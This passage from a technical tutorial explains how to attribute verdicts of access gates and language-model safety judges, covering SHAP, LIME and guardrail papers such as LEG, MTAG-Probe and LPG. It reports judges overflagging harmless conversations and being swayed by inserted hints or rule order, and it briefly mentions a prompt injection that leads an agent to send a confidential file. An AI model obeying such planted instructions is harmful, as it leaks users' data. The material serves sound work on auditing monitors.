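Independent replacement is the better way to find out what a gate responds to, because it never gives credit to a field that the gate doesn't read. The objection about impossible inputs is weak for a rule engine, which applies its rules to any combination of facts. The objection is strong for a trained classifier, so the analyst should first drop or merge fields that cannot vary separately, as she would for LIME. An auditor looking for proxies could use conditional values instead, but comparing the block rates of contractors and employees is simpler and doesn't risk suggesting that the gate reads a field it ignores.

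### Later proposals

Several researchers have since tried to use knowledge about which facts cause others. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to drop symmetry and count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes v(S) so that setting a fact also changes the facts that depend on it. This method needs only a partial causal ordering of the facts, and it separates a fact's direct effect on the output from its effect through other facts.

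In the 1,000 e-mails, the attachment influences the approval and not the other way round. The table gives the results for a blocked e-mail:

| How the method replaces missing facts | C | N |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Conditionally | 0.699 | 0.251 |
| Causally, all orders | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| Causally, causes first | 0.450 | 0.500 |

The causal value for C consists of a direct effect of 0.900 and an indirect effect of −0.225. A confidential attachment directly makes a block more likely, but it also makes an approval more likely, and an approval prevents the block. The causal value is closer to the employee's position than Janzing and colleagues' version, because she changes the real e-mail and not an input field. However, someone has to supply the causal order, and the ranking of C and N depends on how the method uses that order.

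*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* propose compromises between changing inputs freely and staying close to realistic data. No option has become standard, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) still lists random, conditional and interventional replacement as three common choices. It uses "interventional" for replacement that follows the causal structure of the data, whereas SHAP's software uses the word for independent replacement. An analyst should therefore describe the procedure as well as name it.

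### The exact formula for a weighted sum

If a gate's score is a weighted sum, b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, independent replacement gives each feature

φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ in the background)

The calculation needs no sampling and works for any number of features. Lundberg and Lee give the base value as b, but the base value and the SHAP values add up to the score only if the base value is the average score. The average score equals b only when the weighted feature averages sum to zero.

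The zero-trust gate for AWS is almost entirely a sum of this kind. Its login-time feature has a weight of 0.18 and was at its maximum of 1 in the sample record. If 20% of background logins fell outside the user's usual hours, and the feature was 0 for the rest, its direct contribution would be 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. The preprint reports 0.27, which came from running SHAP on a separate classifier.

### KernelSHAP and sampling

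For other models, the main obstacle is the number of feature sets. Four features form 16 sets, eight form 256, and twenty form more than a million. SHAP also averages the gate's output for each set over the background requests. With 100 background requests, eight features take up to 25,600 calls to the gate, and twenty take up to about 105 million.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains all the values from one regression. It has the same form as LIME's, with no penalty on the coefficients and with this weight for a set of size |S|:

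weight = (n − 1) / [ (number of sets of that size) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

With four facts, each set of one or three facts gets a weight of 1/4, and each set of two gets 1/8. LIME would give the least weight to a copy that keeps only one fact, since it differs most from the original, but KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as a copy that keeps three. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero, and the software handles the infinite weight by requiring the surrogate to match the gate exactly on both. Because of this requirement, SHAP's numbers, unlike LIME's, add up to the difference between the gate's outputs for the full set and the empty set.

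If an analyst uses every set of features, the regression returns exact Shapley values for the chosen background. Lundberg and Lee put the computation for n features on the order of 2ⁿ + n³, so with many features she has to sample sets instead. Evaluating 2,000 sets with 100 background requests each takes 200,000 calls, which would take a language-model judge more than two days at one second per call.

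The older alternative is to draw random orders and average each feature's contribution directly. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations for similar accuracy, but direct sampling makes the error easy to see. Suppose we explain the original e-mail with the 50/50 background, drawing one random order and one random background request each time. M's contribution on each draw is either −1 or 0, and after 100 draws the standard error of its average is 0.044. M's true SHAP value differs in size from the others by only 0.031, so the top-ranked fact can easily change between runs. With 10,000 draws the standard error falls to 0.004.

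Drawing more orders does not correct for an unrepresentative background. In the sales department, 10% of mail is confidential, but a random background of 100 e-mails could easily contain 4% to 16% confidential mail. If the external share stays at 90%, the value for confidential content ranges from 0.80 to 0.91, even if the analyst evaluates every set. With 1,000 background e-mails, the range narrows to about 0.84 to 0.87. She can measure both kinds of error by repeating the calculation with new orders and a new background sample.

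### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes the values for models built from decision trees without listing every set of features. Its running time grows with the number, size and depth of the trees instead of doubling with each new feature. SHAP's documentation calls it exact "under several different possible assumptions about feature dependence", and which assumption applies depends on how the analyst calls it. If she supplies a background dataset, the software replaces features independently, which the documentation justifies by citing Janzing and colleagues. If she doesn't, it uses the counts of training examples in each branch. Since version 0.47, the default setting makes this choice automatically, so supplying or omitting the background dataset changes what the values mean.

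Branch counts resemble conditional replacement, but the result depends on how training arranged the tree. In the example of 1,000 e-mails, two trees could both match the gate's decisions perfectly even though one tests the attachment first and the other tests the approval first.

| Calculation | Tree | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP with branch counts | attachment first | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| TreeSHAP with branch counts | approval first | 0.924 | 0.026 |
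| Single-order shortcut | attachment first | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Single-order shortcut | approval first | 0.947 | 0.003 |

The missing approval gets ten times as much credit in one tree as in the other, though the two trees agree on every possible e-mail. With a background dataset, both trees would give 0.900 and 0.050. The last two rows come from a faster approximate option that uses only the order of the tests in the tree. According to the documentation, this option puts too much weight on the lower splits, and here it raises N's share from almost nothing to more than half of the total.

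The software can also split a tree model's SHAP values into effects of single features and effects of pairs. For the sales department's rule, with independent replacement, the confidential content has a single effect of 0.81, the external recipient has 0.01, and the remaining 0.09 belongs to the pair. With the empty reference, both single effects are 0 and the whole effect belongs to the pair. An operator can tell from that split that the rule needs both facts, which she could not tell from two values of 0.5.

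### Probability, log-odds and Isolation Forests

An analyst cannot convert log-odds attributions into probabilities one at a time. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −4 for a harmless e-mail, and each of two warning signs adds 3. Each sign's log-odds attribution is 3, whichever is added first. But the first sign added raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.27, and the second raises it from 0.27 to 0.88. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each sign's probability attribution is 0.43. To report attributions in probability, the analyst has to rerun SHAP on the classifier's probability output.

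The output format also varies. According to SHAP's documentation, scikit-learn's random forests, unlike XGBoost classifiers, return values for both classes, and those values are in probabilities. For a gate with two classes, the "allow" values are the "block" values with the signs reversed, so someone who reads the wrong set will think the confidential attachment counted in the e-mail's favour.

The zero-trust preprint says that TreeSHAP, SHAP's method for trees, cannot handle an Isolation Forest. The documentation doesn't settle this, because it lists support for only "most" of scikit-learn's tree-based models and never mentions Isolation Forests. An analyst can find out by running TreeExplainer, the software's tool for TreeSHAP, on a fitted forest and checking what the SHAP values add up to.

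That check matters because of the forest's scale. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random until each record is alone, and unusual records need fewer splits. According to *isolation forest*, a documentation page for software that converts these models to another format, scikit-learn averages the path length over the trees and then computes

score = −2^(−average path / normalising constant)

The score is −0.5 when the average path equals the constant and −0.71 when it is half the constant. A method that explains each tree and averages the results can explain the average path length exactly, but those values will not add up to the score. Their signs can also confuse a reader, because a feature that makes a record look anomalous shortens the path and so gets a negative value.

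The preprint did not need TreeExplainer. KernelSHAP requires only the model's outputs, and because each record had eight features, 256 feature sets would have covered every combination. KernelSHAP could have explained the anomaly score directly, on its own scale, with no sampling error beyond the choice of background.

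## Explaining why a language model flagged an action

A language-model judge reads text, so the analyst has no ready-made list of features. She has to divide the text into pieces, decide what to put in place of a piece she removes, and find a score to measure. Running time also matters more than for other gates, because each altered copy requires a call to a model that may need a second or more to answer.

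Suppose the company gives the example rule to such a judge as a two-clause policy. Clause 1 forbids sending from an unmanaged device, and clause 2 forbids sending a confidential file to an outsider without approval. The judge then reads a record of the blocked e-mail: "The device is managed. The recipient is external. The attachment is confidential. No approval is on file." We assume for now that the judge applies the policy perfectly to whatever the text states, so the true reason for the block is still E, C and N together.

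### Units, score and replacement

A unit should be a piece of text that could change while the rest stays the same. For an agent's action, the units might be the arguments of the tool call (the address, the file, the subject line), the messages that led up to it, or the clauses of the policy. Single words are often too small. For example, if the analyst deletes "No" from the record, the last sentence becomes "approval is on file" and the judge allows the e-mail. A word-level explanation would give "No" a large number, which is accurate but tells the employee very little.

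*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes FeatureSHAP, which splits a prompt into meaningful segments before estimating Shapley values. In one code-generation example, two segments received more than 78% of the total attribution. Scoring whole segments gives a short, readable list, but it doesn't show which part of a segment mattered.

Pieces that repeat the same information belong in one unit. If the record also gives the file name as "confidential_pricing.pdf", deleting the sentence about confidentiality leaves the same information in the file name. Removing either mention alone does not change the judge's decision, so an analyst who removed one piece at a time would wrongly conclude that confidentiality had no effect on it.

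The best score is usually the log-odds of the "unsafe" verdict, if the model's interface returns the probabilities of the words it might write next. A single call then gives a number that can change even when the verdict doesn't. If the interface returns only text, the analyst can run each copy several times and use the share of runs that flag the action. This takes more calls and can miss real effects. For example, if removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 6 to 4, the chance of a flag falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so twenty runs with the sentence and twenty without it would most likely all end in a flag.

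A judge model that reasons before it answers usually needs repeated runs anyway. Once it has written "this violates clause 2", the probability of "unsafe" is close to 1 whatever the record contains. The log-odds then mostly reflect the reasoning text, so the analyst has to rerun the model's reasoning for each copy of the record.

*llmSHAP* (2025) examines how this randomness affects Shapley values. If the analyst stores one answer for each copy and reuses it, the values add up exactly but can make the judge look more predictable than it is. Averaging several runs for each copy makes the values more stable, and they still add up exactly if she stores each average and reuses it rather than drawing new runs whenever the calculation needs that copy.

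How she removes a unit can change the judge's verdict. If she deletes "No approval is on file", the record no longer mentions an approval, so a judge that follows clause 2 still blocks the e-mail. If she replaces the sentence with "An approval is on file", the judge allows it. The table shows SHAP values for the verdict under three assumptions, with block coded as 1 and allow as 0.

| How the analyst removes a sentence | M | E | C | N |
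|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes it; the judge assumes an unmentioned device is managed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deletes it; the judge assumes an unmentioned device is unmanaged | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Replaces it with the harmless request's version | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With deletion, the missing approval always gets 0. This is correct for the sentence, because the judge would have blocked the e-mail even without that sentence, but an employee would conclude that an approval wouldn't help. Replacement suits facts that have an obvious harmless version. It also suits tool-call arguments, since a call without a recipient is malformed and the judge might flag it for that reason alone.

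*Shapley in Context* (2026) uses the term "baseline Shapley values" for those computed by replacing every unit with its counterpart from one reference text. The paper studies them for language models that classify financial text and argues that they allow a sound comparison of the same feature's importance in different models. An operator choosing between two judges could use them to compare how strongly each responds to a missing approval, if she uses the same reference text and score for both.

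### How many calls an explanation takes

The number of calls depends on the number of units and on how the analyst samples combinations of them. These counts assume one replacement for each unit and one run of each copy:

| Method | 10 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit at a time | 11 | 201 |
| 4 random orders, each also run in reverse | up to 74 | up to 1,594 |
| 100 random orders | up to 902 | up to 19,902 |
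| Every combination | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

With ten units, the analyst may as well evaluate every combination, since 100 random orders take almost as many model calls. With 200 units, exact values are infeasible to compute. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) had to use KernelSHAP to measure the influence of just 100 adjectives in a prompt. At one second per call, 100 random orders of 200 units take five and a half hours, and running each copy ten times takes more than two days.

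Removing one unit at a time takes little compute, but it scores all four facts 0 for the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, because there are two separate reasons to block that e-mail and either one is enough to block it.

Using very few random orders can also make the attributions unreliable. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) uses SHAP's permutation method, with four orders and five background records, to explain language models that classify financial records. It reports that this setup needed a fifth of the model calls and kept the attributions faithful. That may hold when many fields each add a little to a score, but four orders are too few for a yes/no verdict on the example rule.

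When the comparison is with the harmless request from a managed device, whichever of E, C and N comes last in an order gets all the credit. The method runs each order forwards and backwards, so the first and last of the three get half each and the middle one gets nothing. Four orders therefore can't give the three facts their correct equal shares. In one explanation out of 27, the same fact is in the middle every time and gets 0.

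### Grouping and cheaper estimators

Grouping related units reduces the number of combinations. The analyst treats each group as one player, then divides the group's value among its members. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasts, gives an upper limit on the calls this takes with m groups, where group g has k_g members:

calls ≤ 2ᵐ + 2ᵐ⁻¹ · Σ (2^k_g − 2), summed over the groups

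With 20 units in four groups of five, the calculation takes at most 976 calls, compared with over a million to test every combination. But the grouped values usually differ from the ungrouped Shapley values. If the analyst puts E and C in one group called "message" and leaves N alone, N gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, instead of 1/3 each. The paper advises defining the groups before looking at any results, which also stops an analyst from trying different groupings until she likes the ranking.

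For long inputs, she can first find the important groups and then look inside only those. *TracLLM* (2025) does this by computing the values of text groups layer by layer and keeping a limited number of groups for the next layer. It proves that a group containing one of the responsible texts gets a positive Shapley value in two idealised cases: when any one of those texts is enough to produce the output, and when all of them are necessary.

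Suppose the analyst splits each remaining group in half at each step and keeps the best three of the new groups. She can get from 200 sentences to single ones in about 400 calls if she computes exact values for at most six groups at a time. She needs to keep at least as many groups as there are responsible sentences, and three is just enough for E, C and N. Real text can also fit neither idealised case. If a group contains one sentence that raises the score and another that lowers it, the two can cancel and she may discard the group.

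Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation that the one-at-a-time method needs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage, assuming that the model's output is stable in a sense the paper defines. It also lists existing shortcuts, including using smaller proxy models and reusing the model's stored computation. Reuse helps because a copy without sentence 150 starts with the same 149 sentences as the original, so the model does not need to process those again.

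Methods that look for combinations show a three-part rule such as clause 2 more clearly. *SPEX* (2025) fits a surrogate with terms for groups of units that act together. In an example with 128 sentences, its most important three-way term consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. The method can take tens of thousands of model calls.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many masked copies. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs for those copies and reads the combinations from the trees. It can use fewer copies because important combinations in language models tend to contain smaller combinations that also matter. Clause 2 fits this pattern, since E, C and N each raise the chance of a block on their own across random copies. In its own evaluation, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give one number per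 feature.

Some methods avoid repeated calls to the language model by explaining a different model. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for each token (a word or part of a word) in a context. It stores every context token with a numerical summary of the text before it, finds the stored entries most similar to the current point in the response, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. For this voting model, the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each one.

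The values are exact for the vote, but the language model did not produce its answer by voting. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% at finding the source of a given word, which helps with checking quotations. But an analyst who applied the method to a judge's verdict would explain the wrong model, as happened with the zero-trust gate for AWS.

### LEG, a guardrail that marks words

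A guardrail can also learn to produce a verdict and an explanation in one call. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a classifier with up to 304 million parameters. LEG has one encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers, and two outputs. One output labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word.

Few datasets mark which words make a prompt unsafe, so the researchers generated those labels with GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe. If it gave the correct label both times despite the leading question, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data". This method produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0,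 a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts.

They then compared four methods by F1, which balances how many of the marked words carry the label against how many of the labelled words a method marks. These are the results for the large models trained on AEGIS2.0:

| Method | AEGIS2.0 test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 9.4 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 20.9 |
| Word classifier alone | 69.5 | 57.2 |
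| LEG | 79.6 | 63.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that post-hoc methods are less effective. But the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels of which words are unsafe, so they are evidence about plausibility. LEG and the word classifier also had an advantage because they were trained on labels from the same procedure, whereas LIME and SHAP used such labels only to tune a cut-off.

The comparison provides little evidence about faithfulness. The word classifier beats SHAP by almost 24 points, even though it never decides whether a prompt is safe and so has no decision to explain. LIME and SHAP explained a separate classifier that lacked LEG's word output. If that classifier relied on odd words, a faithful explanation would have listed them and scored lower.

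Human labels give some support to LEG's plausibility. One expert marked unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate. On AEGIS2.0, Cohen's kappa was 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Against the expert's labels on that dataset, LEG scored 66.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.3 when asked directly. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP.

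To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then ran LEG again on the shortened prompt. The F1 for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 87.75 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix, a different dataset with its own trained model, masking three words lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7, perhaps because the harmful meaning in those prompts is spread over more words.

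The AEGIS2.0 result is good evidence that LEG's verdicts depend on the words it marks. It doesn't show that LEG chooses words better than another method would, because neither the paper nor its appendices report results for masking random words or words chosen by LIME or SHAP. Without "hack" and "steal personal data", the example prompt is barely a harmful request, so masking those words would probably have changed a competent guardrail's verdict, whichever method had marked them.

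LEG's word labels also don't show how it reached its verdict, because the prompt classifier uses the encoder's numbers and not the labels. The verdict and the labels can therefore disagree. LEG's clear advantage is speed, since it produces both a verdict and an explanation in about 15 milliseconds. Islam and Surdeanu ran LIME with 1,500 altered copies of each prompt, which would take about 22 seconds on a model of that speed if it processed them one at a time.

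### MTAG-Probe and the turns of a conversation

A judge may flag the last step of a run because of something a user wrote ten messages earlier. An explanation should then start with whole messages rather than words or sentences, because the analyst first needs to know which message to read. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents a dataset and a model for this problem. The model, MTAG-Probe, flags a whole conversation and scores each user message and each word in it.

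Their labels come from experiments, which makes them better evidence of influence than a model's list of suspicious words. The researchers replaced all or part of one user message with neutral text, such as a request to summarise the discussion. They then regenerated the assistant's replies, and another model scored how unsafe these were. They counted a drop of at least 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale as strong evidence that the replaced text had contributed to the unsafe replies, and a drop of 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence. The labels describe what made the assistant misbehave, which may differ from what makes a gate flag the conversation.

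The test set contained 182 unsafe and 182 benign conversations. To check the model's explanations, the researchers deleted 15% of the user's words from each unsafe conversation and counted how often MTAG-Probe's verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

| Words deleted | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's highest-scoring words | 48.4% |
| Random passages in the messages it chose | 44.0% |
| Words chosen by removing one message at a time | 36.8% |
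| Random words from anywhere | 11.2% |
| Words from a list of risky vocabulary | 1.1% |

This test is stronger than LEG's because it includes random deletions. Deleting random passages from the selected messages is almost as effective as deleting the highest-scoring words, so most of the effect comes from choosing the right messages. With 20% of the words deleted, the gap between the two methods shrinks to 0.3 points.

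The paper's F1 of 91.5 for locating text within messages makes the word scores look better than they are. In a related comparison, 82% of the characters that counted towards the score had a positive label, so a program that marked every character would get an F1 of about 90.

The researchers also deleted words and had the assistant answer again. Deleting the words MTAG-Probe selected turned 84.3% of the unsafe final replies into safe ones, but deleting random words did the same for 49.5%, so a large part of the effect comes from disturbing the conversation, whichever words are removed. This result covers only 99 of the 182 conversations, because in the rest the main scoring model did not score the final reply as unsafe even with nothing deleted.

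The most relevant test for someone explaining another company's gate used two existing guardrails, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Deleting the words that MTAG-Probe chose changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts and 28.7% of ShieldGemma's, compared with 17.7% and 15.2% for random words. MTAG-Probe therefore finds text that also matters to other gates, but often not enough of it to change the verdict. An analyst with access to Llama Guard could instead remove each message in turn and measure how the gate's score changes. The paper doesn't compare MTAG-Probe with this method on the two guardrails, and it has no LIME or SHAP baseline.

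Good detection did not guarantee good explanations. Removing the part of MTAG-Probe that relates messages to one another raised its detection score from 94.5 to 97.5, but deleting the words it selected then changed only 17.0% of verdicts. An operator who picks a gate by accuracy alone could get worse explanations.

MTAG-Probe also scores only the user's messages. If an agent read a hostile instruction on a web page and then tried to send the confidential file, the instruction would be in a tool output, which MTAG-Probe does not score. For agents, the analyst has to include tool outputs and earlier assistant messages among the units, as Subramanian and colleagues suggest for future work.

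### The judge's own written reason

A language-model judge can also explain its verdict in words, with little extra computation. Its reason for blocking the e-mail might read: "The message sends a confidential file to an external recipient and no approval is on file." Here, that is the correct minimal sufficient reason, and it is easier to understand than four numbers. But the model learned to write convincing text, so the analyst has to test the explanation.

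*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) regards such reasons as unverified claims. The researchers asked a language model whether each feature of a loan application counted for or against the applicant, then compared its answers with the SHAP values for its own predictions. They treat a mismatch as a warning sign. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* makes the same kind of comparison.

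A mismatch doesn't show which explanation is wrong. The correct written reason for the blocked e-mail doesn't mention the managed device, so it would fail a check against SHAP values from the 50/50 background, which rank the device first. Sampling noise from using only four random orders would add more mismatches.

Changing the input is a more direct test. In a hint-insertion test, the analyst adds a hint that should not affect the verdict, such as "Another reviewer marked this e-mail as risky", and looks for cases where it does. She then checks whether the model's stated reasons in those cases mention the hint.

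Suppose she adds the hint to 200 e-mails that the judge had allowed. The judge now blocks 40 of them and mentions the hint in ten of its reasons, a disclosure rate of 25%. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so she should also rerun the 200 e-mails without the hint. If eight verdicts change, the hint caused only about 32 of the 40 changes, and the disclosure rate is closer to 31%. Marioriyad and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped dates.

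A hint test covers only the influences that someone thinks to insert. It can also overstate how faithful a judge's explanations are, because the judge may mention a hint that didn't affect its decision. To test the reason the judge gave, the analyst has to change the facts cited in that reason.

She can check the judge's reason in two ways. First, she can change a fact that the reason cites and leave everything else the same. If the reason cites a missing approval, adding an approval should lift the block. Second, she can change facts that the reason doesn't cite. Suppose the judge's reason for the original block mentions the external recipient and the confidential attachment but not the missing approval. If adding an approval lifts the block even though both cited facts are still true, the reason was incomplete.

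She needs both checks because some correct reasons fail the one in which she changes only a cited fact. Suppose the unapproved e-mail comes from an unmanaged laptop and the judge cites only the laptop. If she changes the laptop to a managed one, clause 2 still blocks the e-mail. The reason is still correct, and it passes the other check because the judge blocks e-mail from an unmanaged device whatever the other facts are.

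If the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may influence the verdict. An analyst who controls the model can test this by changing "no approval is on file" to "an approval is on file" in the reasoning alone, then letting the model go on to its verdict. If it still blocks the e-mail, the verdict probably did not depend on that sentence. A reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, though it may still be accurate.

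Judges also blame messages in harmless conversations. Subramanian and colleagues asked both the assistant that had taken part in a conversation and a separate safety judge to identify the messages that made it unsafe. On 587 conversations that the researchers had designed to look suspicious but had confirmed to be harmless, the assistants named at least one message in 93.9% and the judges in 81.6%, compared with 42.2% for MTAG-Probe.

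When there was something to find, the judges' first choice was correct 83% of the time, close to MTAG-Probe's 85%. So a judge's answer may be a good guide to where to look after a justified flag, but it is weak evidence that the flag was justified. The question may have encouraged the judges to name something. The judges were also fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the rates may be lower for a current leading model.

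### Verdicts tied to a policy clause

A judge model can give a shorter reason by citing the rule it applied. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a guardrail that takes a list of rules and outputs "safe" or, for example, "unsafe, policy 2". An auditor can look up the cited rule, and a program can count how often the guardrail cites each one.

The analyst can easily test a citation by treating the clauses as units and removing the cited one. If she removes clause 2 from the e-mail policy, a judge that follows the policy should allow the original e-mail. If the judge still blocks it, something other than clause 2 led to the verdict, perhaps a general tendency to treat confidential attachments as dangerous.

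Li and colleagues ran this test on existing models, removing every rule that an unsafe example violated and keeping the rest. The verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, and in 82% when the model reasoned first. For DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply user-supplied policies, the verdict changed in only 36%. The 64% figure is hard to compare with the others because Qwen3-4B detected few of the violations without reasoning. But DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B with reasoning detected violations about equally well, so the gap between them suggests that many of DynaGuard-8B's verdicts did not depend on the violated rules.

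The order of the rules also influenced the verdicts. Shuffling the lists lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on a different test from 81.7% to 74.2%. GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning, gave consistent verdicts for only 66% of the examples on average. An auditor reading one of its explanations would have no reason to suspect that a rule's position on the list had mattered.

LPG's training addresses both problems. Each training example has a different list of rules, so that the model can't learn a fixed order. The training also replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that the model computes as lists of numbers. LPG averages 84.5% accuracy on two policy tests and takes about 0.75 seconds per example, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B when it reasons in text.

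In exchange, nobody can read the reasoning. LPG was the most accurate model tested on a combination of shuffled lists and removed clauses, scoring 72.2% to DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. This overall score doesn't measure how often removing the clause that LPG cited would change its verdict. An operator can measure that on her own policy by removing the cited clause from a few hundred blocked examples that each violate only one clause.

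### What written reasons and attributions omit

SHAP gives E, C and N values of 1/3 each whether all three facts were necessary together or each added a third to the score. A written reason can specify that they were necessary together. It can also cite something missing from the record, such as an approval, and connect it to a clause. An attribution can do this only if the analyst made the missing approval a unit and chose a suitable replacement for it.

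Written reasons seldom show how much each fact mattered. A language model judge may list an unusual sending time, an outside address, a large attachment and a missing approval when only the missing approval changed the verdict. An attribution gives each fact a score for its influence. It can also reveal influences that the judge didn't mention, such as a date or the position of a rule, but only if the analyst varied those parts of the input. If she varies the record but not the policy, the attribution can't show whether the order of the policy's clauses mattered.

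Attributions take much more compute than reasons, so an operator might collect a reason for every block and compute attributions only for a sample. She can also check a single reason by changing one fact at a time. For "external, confidential and unapproved", she runs the original record and four copies, each with one fact changed. A judge that follows the policy blocks the original and the copy with an unmanaged device, and allows the other three. Running each record ten times takes 50 calls. If the results differ from this pattern, she can see which fact to investigate.

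## What attributions leave out even when computed exactly

For a gate with four yes/no facts, an analyst can compute SHAP values from all sixteen possible requests with no sampling error. Even then, the values omit things the employee and the auditor need to know, such as whether the block required every listed fact or only one.

### "And", "or" and "at least two"

Two gates with different rules can have identical SHAP values for the same e-mail. Suppose one gate blocks an e-mail if A and B are both true, and another blocks it if at least one of them is true. Both gates block an e-mail for which A and B are true. To explain the two verdicts, start from a reference e-mail for which both facts are false and add the facts one at a time. The verdict changes with the second fact at the "and" gate and with the first at the "or" gate. SHAP averages over both orders, and each fact comes first in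 one order and second in the other, so A and B get 0.5 each at both gates.

If the sender corrects one fact, the "and" gate lets the e-mail through, but the "or" gate still blocks it.

| | Block if A and B | Block if A or B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Effect of flipping A alone, then B alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| What the sender must correct | either fact | both facts |

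Flipping one fact at a time distinguishes the two gates, but the resulting numbers are a poor explanation on their own. The two 1s add up to twice the change in the verdict, and a reader could take the two 0s to mean that neither fact mattered. SHAP avoids both problems by making the values add up to 1. But A and B are interchangeable in each rule, so any method that gives interchangeable facts equal values and makes the values add up to 1 must assign 0.5 to each fact for both gates, no matter how much computation it uses.

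LIME does slightly better, though with equal weights it also gives each fact 0.5 at both gates. At the default kernel width for two columns, the coefficients are 0.61 each at the "and" gate and 0.39 each at the "or" gate. An analyst who saw both lists would know that the gates differ, but an employee who saw only her own could not tell whether correcting one fact would be enough.

The more facts a gate uses, the more rules share the same attribution. If an e-mail has all 20 warning flags and the reference has none, SHAP gives each flag 0.05 whether it takes one flag, ten or all 20 to trigger the gate. To avoid triggering it, the sender would have to clear 20 flags in the first case, 11 in the second and one in the third.

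Pair effects show some of the gate's logic. At the "and" gate, the whole effect belongs to the pair, as it did for the sales department's rule. At the "or" gate, the single effects are 1 each and the pair's effect is −1. But with three facts, pair effects can fail to identify the rule. If a gate blocks when at least two of three facts are true, and all three are true, every pair effect is 0 and every single effect is 1/3. A score that added 1/3 for each true fact would produce the same numbers.

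*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot model some extremely simple functions, even when there is only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For the two gates above, an explanation could list {A, B} as one group for the "and" gate, and {A} and {B} as separate groups for the "or" gate. These groups are the minimal sufficient reasons, and the sender could use them to work out what to correct.

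### Facts that played no part in the decision

With each fact true half the time, M had the largest absolute SHAP value for the blocked e-mail, even though M is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how often such mismatches occur. With four yes/no facts, there are 65,534 rules that don't always give the same answer. They computed exact SHAP values for all sixteen requests under each of these rules, using the same background.

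| Problem | Rules with the problem for at least one request | Share of all rule-request pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact gets a value other than 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant fact outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant fact gets 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant fact outranks every other fact | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the percentages in the middle column, which count a rule even if only one of its sixteen requests has the problem. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is closer to the risk for a single explanation. The blocked e-mail belongs in the bottom row, so it is an extreme case. Across the example rule's sixteen requests, an irrelevant fact gets a non-zero value in fourteen, but it outranks a relevant fact only in the e-mail the employee asked about.

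These percentages also give every possible rule equal weight, and most of those rules look nothing like a policy a company would write, so the percentages don't measure how often SHAP would misrank the facts at a real gate.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such rules exist for larger numbers of facts too. One of their proofs carries over to the device in the example rule. Suppose that switching to a managed device never turns an allowed e-mail into a blocked one, and turns at least one blocked e-mail into an allowed one. Take any blocked e-mail from a managed device.

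M must be irrelevant to this block. Suppose a minimal sufficient reason contained M. Without M, the reason would also cover requests from unmanaged devices. If the gate allowed one of these, it would also allow the same request from a managed device, but the original reason guarantees that the gate blocks that request. The gate must therefore block the unmanaged requests too, so the reason is sufficient without M and was not minimal.

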